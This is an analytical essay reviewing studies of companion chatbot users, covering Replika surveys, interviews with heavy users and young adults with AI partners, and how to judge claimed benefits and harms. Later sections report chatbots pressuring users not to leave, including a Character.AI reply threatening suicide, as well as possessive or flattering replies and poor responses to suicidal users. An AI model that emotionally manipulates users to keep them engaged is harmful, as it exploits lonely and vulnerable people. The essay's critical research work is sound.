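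The reply is least convincing about the company's role. According to the reply, the team's communications with Replika were limited to what the university's ethics board needed. But in the paper, the team reports recruiting from a list of app users, and 404 Media found a Reddit post in which a user shared an invitation from Replika itself to "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence". Participants spent 45 to 60 minutes answering and received a $20 gift card. A request from the app's maker to do this probably appealed most to people who were fond of the app.

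Luka has used the Stanford study heavily. Kuyda promoted it on podcasts, and in the month it appeared she announced a mental health coaching app called Tomo. *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing* (Chow, 2025) reports that in January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Luka. One of the groups, TJLP (2025), says Luka's advertising targets vulnerable people. In their complaint, the groups call Luka's use of the study "cherry-picked", which is a reasonable description of the screen for new users.

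Later researchers have examined how chatbots respond to people who mention suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) reports that newer models respond much better than older ones to explicit statements from simulated teenagers, but that some tests still draw harmful replies. These findings don't establish whether Replika saved the 30 students, but they do show that the response a suicidal person gets depends a great deal on which chatbot they use and when. A result from the Replika of 2021 is therefore weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

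### Friend, partner or occasional pastime

Surveys of companion-app users also differ on how users see the chatbot. In one survey that Smith and colleagues cite, 88% of 145 Replika users called it their partner, while only about half of the Stanford students saw it as a friend. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of users, and neither figure describes Replika users as a whole.

People seem to feel closer to companion apps than to general assistants. In a study described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), De Freitas and his colleagues asked Replika users to rate how close they felt to the chatbot and to various people. Users rated it above colleagues and close friends, and below only a close family member. ChatGPT users rated their chatbot below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion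 more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a beloved pet.

This is good evidence about attachment, but not about how the app affects friendships. Someone may rank a chatbot above their friends because they were never close to those friends.

Most regular users may be less involved than this suggests. *Chatbot Companionship* (Pataranutaporn and Liu, 2024) studied active users of companion chatbots, and MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports a survey of 404 regular users. In that survey, 12% were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. Only 15% logged on every day, and over 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. These users differ greatly from the typical respondent in the Stanford survey, where nearly half were severely lonely.

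### Asking about harm

Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020), in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, asked 66 Replika users, "Has your Replika had any impact on you in any way? If so, how?" They avoided asking about social support, in case the question led people to report it. Their wording lets people report a bad effect or none. However, the respondents were Facebook and Reddit users who chose to answer without pay, and people with nothing to report had little reason to take part.

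For *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), Chandra, Naik and colleagues surveyed 283 American adults about psychological harm from conversational AI between July and September 2024, nearly all through a paid testing website. Participants had to have used a conversational AI, identify as having lived experience of mental health problems, and have suffered a negative psychological impact from the AI. The survey asked them to recall an incident and describe what the AI had done, what was going on in their lives at the time, how it affected them and what might have prevented it.

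After a few unusable answers were removed, the data covered 290 incidents from 279 people. Of these incidents, 51% interfered with the person's daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and up to a year or more in 8%.

The reported incidents varied widely. An AI gave potentially harmful diet plans to a participant with an eating disorder. Another participant asked about the symptoms and causes of genetic diseases and got distressing personal stories about patients. A third sent a photograph of themselves and received unsolicited advice on changing their appearance. From these accounts, Chandra and colleagues identified 19 harmful AI behaviours, 21 kinds of psychological impact and 15 circumstances in the user's life that affect the outcome. The circumstances are perhaps the most useful part, because the same diet plan can endanger some readers and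 have no effect on others.

Few of these people seem to have been looking for companionship. ChatGPT was the AI in 70% of the incidents, and the most common purposes were getting advice (56%), research (40%) and learning (29%). The study therefore provides more evidence about general assistants than about companion apps, and it shows that people can be hurt by a chatbot they regard as a tool.

The survey does not measure how often that happens. The screening excluded everyone who had used AI without being harmed, so the 51% describes the severity of harmful incidents, not the risk to users. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), a review of the research, likewise treats dependency and displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as effects in the population.

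### Comparing a chatbot with a human partner

*The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan study, compared companion chatbot users with people in human relationships. The researchers recruited 150 American adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Fifty were in an intimate relationship with a chatbot, 50 had a long-distance partner and 50 had a partner nearby. All answered the same questions about intimacy, satisfaction and loneliness, with "chatbot" in place of "partner" where needed.

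The chatbot group averaged 5.70 on a seven-point intimacy scale, compared with 6.16 for long-distance couples and 6.18 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but 5.70 is still high. People who reported more intimacy were more satisfied, and this link was about equally strong in all three groups. The team found no significant difference in satisfaction between the groups and concluded that relationships with chatbots can be as satisfying as relationships with people.

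That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The test compared people with the same level of intimacy, but the chatbot group scored lower on intimacy. Since satisfaction rises with intimacy, the chatbot users were probably somewhat less satisfied on average before that adjustment. With 50 people in each group, the study could also easily miss a modest difference. The team dropped a question about love from the satisfaction scale because the answers did not fit with the rest. Participants in the two human groups had been in their relationships for almost two years on average, although the stated limit for joining was a year and a half.

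In the written answers, one participant felt they had "a friend for life", while another, who had also passed the screening for an intimate relationship, called the chatbot a "private support tool". Although satisfied with their chatbots, 27 of the 50 participants would have liked the relationship to become physical in some way, for instance by giving the chatbot a robot body.

People tend to leave relationships that make them unhappy, so surveys of those who stay overstate satisfaction with both human and chatbot partners. But deleting an app is much easier than leaving a partner with whom one shares a lease or a child. People who are still with a chatbot after a year are therefore likely to be a more contented group than people who are still with a spouse.

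### The people who left

Surveys of current users can make a companion app look more helpful than it is if the people it harms are more likely to stop using it. Suppose that 1,000 people install an app, and that it helps 100 of them, harms another 100 and makes no difference to the rest. A month later, 80 of those it helped are still using it, along with 20 of those it harmed and 200 of the others. Even if all 300 remaining users answered a survey accurately, it would find that the app had helped 27% of them and harmed 7%. The app would look four times as likely to help as to harm, when the two were equally likely.

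Many people who try companion apps probably stop using them. A 2025 national survey of American teenagers, which De Freitas summarises, found that 72% had tried an AI companion but only 52% used one at least a few times a month. A survey of regular users would therefore miss more than a quarter of those who had ever tried one. Survey evidence about suicide has a more serious gap, because a suicidal student whom Replika did not help might have died before the survey.

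However, the people these surveys miss may not all have been disappointed. The 20-year-old who deleted her Character.AI chatbot after a breakup left because she was enjoying life again, and a survey of current users would have missed her. If many people leave because they feel better, such surveys could make an app look worse than it is and its remaining users look lonelier. Surveys of current users can't show whether more people leave because they are disappointed or because they feel better.

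These surveys establish that some people sincerely hold these beliefs, and they show which benefits and harms those people have in mind. Thirty volunteered statements are enough to justify serious research on suicide and chatbots. The chatbot should be fixed even if only one person with an eating disorder got a dangerous diet plan. To estimate how many lives an app has changed, researchers would at least have to draw a random sample from everyone who installed it and question them a year later, including those who had deleted it. Luka could help, since it presumably still has the email addresses of many former users.

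## Interviews with adult users of Replika and ChatGPT

In a long interview, users can explain how a chatbot became a friend and what they think it changed, in far more detail than in a survey. But interviewers mostly recruit from user forums and often choose people who are already close to a chatbot, so they miss many of the same people that surveys of current users miss.

### The early Replika studies

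*My Chatbot Companion* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2021) reports some of the first detailed interviews, which researchers in Oslo held with 18 people who had developed a friendship with Replika. Most had installed it out of curiosity, and their first conversations were superficial. As they came to trust it, they told it more and felt closer to it. Some later talked to it less often but valued it just as much. The participants shared secrets earlier than they would have with a person because they did not fear being judged, according to *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, an article from SINTEF, the institute where Skjuve worked.

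Some of the 18 interviewees credited Replika with changes in their lives. One said that feeling comfortable with Replika had made them comfortable talking to other people. Another said it had repeatedly encouraged her to take up her old hobbies, which enriched her life. Skjuve also thought Replika might have led some users to isolate themselves more without seeing this as bad. If so, asking users whether a chatbot has harmed them would not reveal this isolation.

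All 18 were already close to Replika, so their increased trust in it is unsurprising. Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), adds interviews with 25 people who had recently started using it. Their relationships developed in different ways. Rewards such as greater self-reflection seemed to help a relationship develop, and technical faults to hinder it.

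Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2022), in *My AI Friend*, asked 19 users to describe a friendship with a person and then their friendship with Replika. Nearly all said they had little in common with Replika, which forgot earlier conversations and had no experiences of its own to share. Most trusted it with their inner thoughts and liked being able to talk to it at any hour. Most also said that they and Replika cared for each other, but that the friendship revolved around the user. One called it "friendship lite" and said it was better than having no friends at all. A few thought it was the same as a human friendship.

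The team had picked these 19 people because they called Replika a friend, but five had ended the friendship by the time of the interviews. Four of those five had a human partner, compared with five of the 14 who were still friends with Replika. The numbers are far too small to show that having a partner makes people leave. The complaints about memory are dated, because Replika then ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are several generations older than today's language models.

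### Two hundred heavy users

Manoli and colleagues recruited 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users through Prolific and through groups on Facebook, Reddit and Discord. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. After completing a survey, 15 users of each chatbot took part in video or audio interviews of 45 to 90 minutes, for which they received $30.

Three hours a week is a lot, and the team acknowledges that the results may not apply to casual users or to people who have stopped. Only three of the 15 ChatGPT users were women, compared with eight of the 15 Replika users, and the Replika users were on average seven years older. A difference between the two groups' results could therefore be due to age or sex rather than the app.

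The survey found few differences in personality between the two groups. Manoli and colleagues also describe the groups' mental health as broadly similar, but this is less certain. Replika users were significantly more depressed and scored higher on anxiety and loneliness. The differences in anxiety and loneliness were not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, but with about 100 people per group, the survey could easily miss real differences of that size.

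### Companions used as assistants, and the reverse

In the survey, participants ranked 16 roles by how well each described their use of the chatbot. The table gives the average rank of six roles, from 1 (least important) to 16 (most important).

| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
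| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

Most people used each product roughly as its maker advertises it, and both groups ranked "advisor" fairly high. Few Replika users ranked "partner" close to its average rank of 10.0. Their ranks were more spread out than random choices would be, so many must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

The uses of the two chatbots overlapped more in the interviews. Fourteen of the 15 Replika users mainly wanted companionship, but about half also used it for practical things, such as improving their language skills or keeping a diary. Thirteen of the 15 ChatGPT users saw it mainly as a productivity tool, but about a third also turned to it for emotional support. One man first asked it medical questions after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and later confided in it. A 23-year-old who felt isolated after moving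 to a new city said ChatGPT helped him "like a counselor".

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people's ideas of what each chatbot is for may change more slowly than how they use it. A simpler explanation is that a ranking shows which role comes first, not how much the others matter. The father of the sick boy could rank "assistant" first both before and after he began to confide in ChatGPT, even though his relationship with it had changed a great deal.

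One Replika user, a 40-year-old woman with a chronic disability, had two chatbots, one as a friend and one as a mentor. She told the mentor all about the friend and treated the mentor "almost" as a relationship counsellor. A survey that allowed only one relationship label for Replika would have missed this arrangement.

### What people want that other people can't give

Participants liked chatbots partly because they seemed human. Replies felt personal and responsive, and several Replika users found them warmer than the replies they got from people. One 50-year-old woman said her chatbot gave her the attention and care she missed in her long-term relationship with a man.

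They also liked some of the ways chatbots differ from humans. A man of 51 pointed out that nobody would tolerate a curious person asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A manager asked ChatGPT about things he was too embarrassed to admit he did not know at work. The woman with two Replikas valued that they would probably never reject or leave her.

Users can also undo exchanges with a chatbot in a way they cannot with people. The 50-year-old woman once asked her Replika whether it should advise her to delete the app if it loved her unconditionally. It replied that it wanted a vacation of a week or two. She was heartbroken, pleaded for forgiveness, and then erased the conversation from its memory.

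Manoli and colleagues conclude that their participants use chatbots to supplement human relationships rather than replace them. Nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, and every participant named something that only people could provide. A man who called himself married to his Replika took it for walks in the park on his phone, but said this wasn't the same as holding hands with someone.

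However, at least one participant doesn't fit this conclusion. A 43-year-old divorced father said he "stopped looking for human dates" as soon as he met his Replika, because it gave him all he needed without the "baggage" that people bring. This may be social displacement, but he had also come to believe that romance was no longer realistic for a divorced man raising a child. He might have stopped dating even without the chatbot, in which case it filled time he would have spent alone. Or he might have tried dating again after a year or two.

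### Bounded personhood

Many participants loved or depended on a chatbot without treating it as a conscious being. Manoli and colleagues call this "bounded personhood". The man who was married to his Replika said she was "like a person but better", but he was "not ready" to believe that she had thoughts and feelings. The 23-year-old who confided in ChatGPT doubted that it was alive, but he would hesitate to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it".

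Some participants held back because they weren't ready to grant human status to something that isn't human, some because they feared becoming dependent, and others because they felt the relationship served only them. Manoli and colleagues add that holding back may be useful in itself, since people who regard a companion as software owe it little and can switch it off without guilt. Shame may also play a part, because people who hide a relationship from friends have a reason to tell themselves it isn't quite real.

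The idea describes some users much better than others, because the boundary is weaker or absent for people who believe that AI has humanlike qualities or is sentient. The paper attributes this tension to the "vast majority" of Replika users, but also reports that about half of those interviewed believed their chatbot really had humanlike qualities. In the survey, 28% of Replika users and 9% of ChatGPT users thought that some AI was already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences.

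Participants also said that conversations felt real while they were happening, and that doubts came when they stopped to think. Asking them whether a chatbot is conscious prompts this kind of reflection, so the same person might sincerely call a chatbot "my partner" while talking to it and "a program" in a questionnaire.

A chatbot may harm a user's other relationships even if the user knows what it is. The father who stopped dating could believe that his Replika was only software and still spend every evening with it.

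### Changes for better and worse

All 15 Replika users reported benefits to their mental health, and many said their loneliness or anxiety eased immediately. A 41-year-old woman isolated by her divorce called the effect "pretty immediate and pretty powerful". The 50-year-old woman said her Replika had helped her develop the self-respect she had long lacked in her relationship and feel less anxious around people. More than half of the ChatGPT users described practical gains, such as having "an edge" at work.

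The woman with two Replikas gave the most specific account. Because of her disability, she had got into the habit of going out as little as possible. She and her Replika wrote a plan for going out in which she could text it if she needed help, and she credited it with helping her overcome her withdrawal.

About a third of the 30 interviewees also reported negative consequences, including shame. A 32-year-old man kept his Replika secret from family and friends because "they would think I am crazy". A 32-year-old woman had started using ChatGPT for her studies, came to rely on it for everything and felt she could no longer think for herself. She then began monitoring her young son's use of ChatGPT.

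Manoli and colleagues report that a third of users experienced "more serious psychological distress". This figure seems to cover quite different problems, since the examples range from worries about medical or banking details to disturbing role play, which three Replika users experienced. One of them, the woman with two Replikas, had nightmares for a few days after a chatbot suddenly described sexualised violence and she could not change the subject.

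One user does not blame a Replika when it says something hurtful. She tells herself that "this is not them" but programming they don't control. Yet she credited Replika with the plan that helped her leave the house, which the same programming produced. Users who love a chatbot may often divide credit and blame this way, as people do with those they love. If so, their accounts will tend to overstate the chatbot's benefits and understate its harms, even when every event they describe is true.

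### Can interviews show "measurable changes"?

Manoli and colleagues introduce these accounts by writing that chatbot relationships produce "measurable changes in mental health, interpersonal confidence, and daily behaviors". The changes may be real, but the researchers did not measure them. Survey participants reported their depression, anxiety and loneliness only once, after they had been using a chatbot for at least a month, and interviewees described everything earlier from memory.

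Some of the changes could have been measured. The woman with the plan could have noted how often she left the house each week, before making the plan and for a few months afterwards. Her messages would show when she wrote to Replika from outside. Friends of the 50-year-old woman could have said whether she had become more confident around people.

Measuring a change would not show what caused it. Many participants turned to a chatbot during a separation, after a move or while a child was ill. The 41-year-old woman's lasting improvement, for instance, may be partly due to the time that had passed since her divorce. Her account is better evidence of the quick relief she felt during and after a conversation.

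The account of the plan is stronger evidence. The woman had avoided going out for years, so she was less likely to have recovered by chance in the same few weeks. She also described believable steps by which the chatbot could have helped. Someone anxious about going out may well find it easier with a companion to text. Still, she may have made the plan because she was already determined to change, and a friend willing to answer her texts might have helped as much.

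Even a real gain in confidence could either improve a person's relationship or end it. The 50-year-old woman could use her new self-respect to ask more of her partner, which might improve the relationship, or she could decide that she deserves better and leave him. Either outcome might be good for her.

Elsewhere in the paper, Manoli and colleagues warn that the links they found between people's views of their own chatbot and their views of AI in general are only correlations, and they call for studies that follow users over time. The same caution should apply to the claim about users' lives, as it does in Chen and Hiniker's interviews with young adults who had AI partners. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial, found no significant overall effect on social health, though its participants chatted for only ten minutes a day.

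The interviews support the more modest claim that some heavy users believe a chatbot made them more confident or less withdrawn, and that a few can describe how in enough detail for someone to check.

### Long-term users in China

Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, interviewed ten people in mainland China, aged 19 to 45, who had used apps such as Talkie and Soul for seven to 18 months and spent 35 minutes to two hours a day on them. One was a software engineer who talked to his chatbot after night shifts, and another was a woman who had sought support after a breakup.

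The interviewers asked users directly about changes in their social lives, including whether they had avoided people "because of the AI companion" and whether it had made them more confident. Such questions can prompt people to name the chatbot as a cause, but the interviewers asked about both good and bad effects, so they did not steer users toward only one kind.

One user said the app had taught them how to joke with colleagues, and that they now dared to speak up more offline. Another retreated to it during arguments "because it never argues back". These statements are more useful here than general reports of feeling better because they describe particular dealings with other people. According to Liu and colleagues, many of the ten participants had learned to express their feelings more clearly or start conversations more readily. However, the paper gives no counts, and it attributes one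 quotation to an eleventh participant, although only ten people took part.

Some users had introduced their chatbot to friends or invited friends to try the app with them. They were also more likely to call it a "confidant" or "partner" than a "lover". Liu and colleagues relate both habits to Chinese culture. This may be right, but they selected people who were willing to talk about their experiences. Such people are probably less secretive than most, which could also explain why they told their friends.

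The team then surveyed 612 people and found that those more attached to their chatbot also reported more social participation in real life, with a correlation of 0.43. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefits of attachment spill over into offline life. There are several reasons to doubt it:

- The survey was open only to people who had used an app for at least six months, but 39% of the sample reported three months or less.
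- The sample does not look much like the users of a companion app. A quarter have a PhD, and 23% are over 65.
- One of the five statements that measure attachment is "I am willing to introduce my AI companion to friends". People with plenty of friends can agree with it more easily, which could produce some of the correlation by itself.
- Only one of the five statements about social participation concerns what people do, namely arranging gatherings. The others ask whether they feel satisfied, willing, energised or confident. Someone who has withdrawn from friends and doesn't mind would be satisfied with seeing them rarely.

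Even without these problems, the correlation could run the other way, because outgoing people may simply warm to chatbots more quickly.

After the interviews, the researchers noted that the questionnaire should include a statement about social avoidance, to follow up on the account of the user who retreated from arguments. None of the five statements about social participation covers avoidance. That user could see friends every week, enjoy their company and agree with all five statements, but still turn to the app whenever a friend started an argument.

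## Interviews and diaries of young adults with AI partners

Chen and Hiniker of the University of Washington limited their September 2026 study to people who had an AI partner when they were between 18 and 25, partly because a young adult whose first partner is a chatbot may take what they learn from it into relationships with people. They asked participants how their relationships with AI partners began, grew and ended, and what they thought had changed in their lives as a result.

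### Sixteen people and their old chats

Chen and Hiniker recruited 16 people through posts on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and by writing to people who had talked publicly about an AI partner. The eight women and eight men came from seven countries. Ten had used companion apps, and six had dated a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Each received $30 for a Zoom interview in the spring or summer of 2026. The interviews lasted 66 minutes on average.

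People willing to discuss an AI partner for an hour probably had more intense relationships than people who flirted with a chatbot for a week. The two researchers acknowledge this limitation in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, their second paper on the same 16 people, and add that stigma may have kept others from taking part or made participants hold things back.

The study also had a diary, though an unusual one. Researchers normally use diaries to record events soon after they happen. Janssens, Bos and colleagues (2018), in *A qualitative approach to guide choices for designing a diary study*, describe electronic diaries as a way to record feelings and behaviour in the moment. Another diary study, *Object-centered family interactions for young autistic children*, explains that people forget less when they keep a diary than when they are interviewed, because less time passes between an event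 and the record of it.

Chen and Hiniker's participants had one week after the interview to go back through their old chats and paste screenshots of key moments onto an online board. The board had 13 prompts, such as the start of the relationship or a conversation with tension in it. Twelve people did this, and a thirteenth handed over their whole chat history. This was a sensible alternative to a daily record, because a turning point could have come at any time in a relationship of a year or more, and a diary kept for one week would probably have missed it.

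The screenshots preserve the chatbot's exact words, which people rarely remember. But the participants chose which screenshots to share, and they made most of their comments long after the event. The prompts also suggested what to say. One offered the sentence "When we talked about ___, I realized the relationship had changed because I felt ___." Anyone who completed it as written had to name a conversation that changed the relationship, even if there wasn't one. Participants could reword or skip the sentence, though they earned more for completing more entries.

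*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), another interview study, warns that people's recollections can't establish whether AI companions displace human relationships, and recommends diaries and long-term studies. To show whether this happens, a diary would have to start early in the relationship with the AI and record, for instance, whom the person saw each day, rather than look back through old chats.

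### How the relationships began

Most participants described little support from their families, and many were lonely or worried about exams when they started. A 22-year-old man said his mother had always been emotionally abusive and that he could not tell his friends about it. A 21-year-old student turned to Character.AI while her human boyfriend was thinking of leaving her. Others wanted to try out a fantasy, including an 18-year-old woman who dates only women in real life but whose AI partners had all been male. Some started after seeing other people's chats on TikTok or YouTube.

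Some of the later improvement may simply have come with time, as with the heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed. People who start at an unusually bad moment tend to feel better later whatever they do, an effect called regression to the mean. But not everyone starts at a bad moment. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), another interview study, 16 participants began out of curiosity about the technology or after seeing others talk to AI on social media.

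Sometimes the chatbot suggested the relationship. According to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a 23-year-old woman who used Claude and Gemini received an essay that ended with the words "Thanks to my human partner". When she asked what this meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she agreed. An 18-year-old woman, by contrast, had to tell DeepSeek that she loved it for three or four days before it accepted her.

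### How they deepened

Participants became more attached because the chatbot was always available, required little of them and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. One woman went from chatting for about two hours a day to chatting all day. Another, aged 20, had an AI partner that played a professor. She told him she was pregnant so that he would have a child for company while she was away in the real world, and they role-played prenatal check-ups and shopping for baby clothes.

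The student with the boyfriend said that after talking to her AI partner, "I feel like I got my socialization for the day". This sounds like social displacement, since someone who has had enough company is less likely to call a friend, but she also said everybody else in her life was busy, so on many of those days she might otherwise have talked to nobody.

Many participants were ashamed of the relationship, and some hid it. A 20-year-old man lied about it to his artist friends, who strongly oppose AI. Secrecy makes the participants' accounts harder to check. A friend who doesn't know about the chatbot might notice that someone has become more confident or is less often free in the evenings, but can't say whether the change began with the chatbot.

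### Break-ups and returns

Thirteen of the 16 had conflicts with their AI partner. Seven broke up with it, and five of those seven went back.

Some relationships suffered when the software changed or lost information. After updating her app, the DeepSeek user could no longer open her conversation, and she later learned she might never get it back. Others ended because the original need had passed, as with an 18-year-old man who lost interest once his exams were over. A woman who had dated her Replika wanted someone to do things with, but it could discuss a film only by searching the web for things to say.

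Some chatbots sent messages pressuring users not to end the relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports that a 21-year-old woman tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI chatbot and received the reply "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself". She knew the chatbot was not a real person, but the reply frightened her enough that she is wary of trying another AI relationship.

Several of those who returned to their AI partners said they were lonely. The woman with the AI professor could not stay away for more than a few days and compared the relationship to taking drugs. A 24-year-old man returned after about a year and thought he would need his AI partners less if he had a more active social life. The student with the boyfriend still talks to her AI partner but now calls it "a free therapy option" and is trying to break away.

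In Chen and Hiniker's study, five of the seven people who broke up with an AI partner went back, but it is unclear from this how hard these relationships are to leave. The study lists six of the 16 relationships as ended, more than the two break-ups after which the person never returned. Either some people drifted off without counting it as a break-up, or some went back and then left again. Participants also experienced losing access to a chatbot as a kind of break-up, and going back after a technical fault is different from going back after deciding to leave.

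Chen and Hiniker note that these relationships followed roughly the same course as human ones. This pattern may partly reflect their interview questions, which covered in order how the relationship started, developed, continued and ended. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* found similar stages of exploration, intimacy and dissolution, but three participants thought a break-up unlikely or unnecessary. One expected to be with their AI partner for eternity.

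### Gains and losses in the same person

Most of the 16 participants thought their AI partner had been good for their well-being overall, but several described both helpful and harmful changes.

| Participant | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 21, Replika | Gained the confidence to make friends at college | Stopped joining calls with her friends |
| Woman, 21, Character.AI, has a boyfriend | Recognises her emotions and lashes out less | Finds it harder to comfort other people |
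| Woman, 21, Character.AI, possessive AI partner | Knows to avoid possessive men | Skipped classes and stopped studying for exams |
| Man, 22, ChatGPT | Knows he wants a partner who can comfort him | Wishes a partner could be "a little more obedient" |
| Woman, 20, Maoxiang | Learned what it is like to love someone | Would now accept "a marriage without love" |

The second woman in the table grew up in a family where people shouted when they were frustrated. Her AI partner kept asking how she felt, and she says she learned to pause before reacting. She also says that after receiving so much validation, she has become less able to validate others. If both are true, she might now be calmer in arguments but less help to a friend in trouble. She would have to weigh one effect against the other to say whether AI had improved her relationships.

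Some participants also describe benefits related to their treatment. The 23-year-old woman who used Claude and Gemini says that her AI partner nudges her to take her medication and that she now takes it much more reliably. A 20-year-old autistic man who sees a therapist twice a week uses the app Kindroid when he has a meltdown between sessions. His family tells him to use it, and after about 20 minutes he goes back to the living room feeling better.

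This last account is better evidence than most because the effect happens quickly, repeatedly and in front of other people. But twenty minutes alone in his room might calm him just as well, which he could test by leaving the phone in the living room a few times.

People can disagree about whether a change is a loss. A 23-year-old woman said that talking to her AI partner made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She called him "probably the biggest victim of that" but did not think it was a big problem, and nobody interviewed him. A 19-year-old man said that comparing people with Grok, his "perfect model", made him notice their flaws sooner. He thinks this makes him a better judge of people, but Chen and Hiniker consider it an unrealistic expectation.

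Many of the gains also concern relationships that have not happened yet. Someone who now insists on a partner who listens may find a better one, or may turn down people who would have made them happy. Feeling more confident does not always help either. The woman with the possessive partner could not tell whether its advice was right or just what she wanted to hear. An experiment that Chen and Hiniker cite found that AI that flatters people makes them less willing to repair a quarrel.

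Chen and Hiniker write in their abstract that the relationships "improved participants' subjective wellbeing" and "reduced symptoms of mental health disorders". They did not measure symptoms before and after, so this wording is stronger than the study supports and hard to reconcile with their warning about causal effects.

### Beyond the computer

Four of the 16 participants wondered or believed they might one day share a reality with their AI partner outside the computer, in this life or another. A 26-year-old man who saw his ChatGPT partner as a god imagined waking up in her arms after his death. The 22-year-old man was cycling home in tears one night when he thought he heard something and stopped to look around in case his AI partner had come into the real world to find him. He later recognised that he had developed a fixation on her.

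The abstract reports "a surprising 25%", or four of the 16 participants, but this figure counts a frightening moment on a bicycle together with a settled belief about the afterlife. It is also a poor guide to how common such ideas are. Even if the participants had been a random sample of young adults with AI partners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to about 50%. Most participants treated their imagined scenes with a chatbot as enjoyable fiction.

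### The man who stopped therapy

The 24-year-old man who stopped his medication and therapy lives in the Brazilian countryside and dated ChatGPT for six to twelve months. He had relied on medication to cope with anxiety and exams. He said he could give up both treatments because ChatGPT helped him manage stress and suggested activities to improve his physical health. He says the relationship "has been really good for me".

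He may be right. If he followed the suggestions and became more active, that could well have eased his anxiety. But there are other things that could have done so too:

- The treatment may have worked. People often stop a treatment because they already feel better, in which case the therapist deserves some of the credit that went to ChatGPT.
- His previous girlfriend did not like him talking to anyone and, he said, would have locked him in a room if she could. Being free of her may have helped more than anything a chatbot wrote.
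- He had taken more exams by then, and familiar exams can be less frightening.
- He may have turned to ChatGPT when his anxiety was at its worst, so that it was likely to ease anyway.

The order of events would help to separate these explanations, but Chen and Hiniker give no dates. If his anxiety began to ease before he met his AI partner, the treatment or the end of his relationship with his girlfriend would be a better explanation. He took part in the diary study, and his chats could show whether ChatGPT ever encouraged him to stop treatment, but neither paper quotes such a message.

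Even if ChatGPT led him to stop therapy, that may not have been good for him. Someone can feel well for months after giving up a treatment and then relapse. His relationship with ChatGPT has since ended, so if it was keeping his anxiety down, he may find the next exams harder. Chen and Hiniker note that a patient and therapist should usually decide together when to end therapy, and that their participants didn't express this concern.

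He also lost a person he could talk to. He told nobody about his AI partner because he expected people to call him crazy, and something private he had told his girlfriend had spread among his friends. A therapist has a duty to keep such things confidential. He said ChatGPT encouraged him to have a life outside the relationship. But *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports that when he complained of being tired of studying, ChatGPT also asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

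Chen and Hiniker discuss his case under the heading "Complementing Formal Mental Health Support", together with that of the woman who takes her medication more reliably. Both say that AI helped their mental health and would say so in a survey. But the heading fits only her case, because she now follows her treatment more closely and he no longer has any.

### The woman who made friends at college

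The 21-year-old woman who credits Replika with helping her make friends at college began talking to it while revising for a mathematics exam, afraid that failing would keep her out of college. The relationship lasted between one and three months, and she texted her AI partner every night until she fell asleep. It told her that she was funnier and cleverer than she thought and that she should "just go and talk to people". She started college "still riding the high" of that summer and took the advice.

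Her account is more convincing than a general statement that AI made her confident, because Replika urged her to do something specific and she did it soon afterwards. She also says her awkwardness would otherwise have stopped her.

The obvious alternative explanation is college itself. New students meet hundreds of strangers who also want friends, and many awkward people make some in the first few weeks. She had also got through the exam that frightened her, and deleting Replika afterwards had freed her evenings. Any of these could have made it easier for her to approach people.

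Hindsight may also have shaped her account, because she described that summer several years later, when she already knew that college had gone well. If she had made no friends, she might now remember the same pep talks as empty flattery. When she logged back in to reread the chats for the study, Replika told her it had missed her. But she did not complete the diary, so her account of the pep talks comes from the interview.

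The same doubts apply to her giving up calls with friends. She was also revising for an exam that she thought would decide her future, and many students in that position see less of their friends. Replika's messages are also inconclusive. When she said she wanted to go out and talk to people, it agreed that she should and added, "But until then, you always have me."

The most useful comparison would be between her and equally shy students who started college without a chatbot. If nearly all of them had good friends by the end of the first term, Replika probably gave her a slightly easier start at best. If many were still eating alone, her own explanation would be much more plausible.

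### Blaming the company

The 18-year-old woman was hurt when DeepSeek told her that she should love someone in the real world, and she blamed the company's restrictions on it. But when it finally agreed to be her partner, she credited the chatbot itself, thinking that "he" might have noticed how much pain she was in.

Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants separated their AI partner from the company behind it, and blamed bad experiences on the company or on regulation. Chatbots can encourage this separation. The woman who used Claude confronted her AI partner after an update made it refuse intimate conversation. It replied that "they" could adjust its parameters at any time and shut down some of its neurons.

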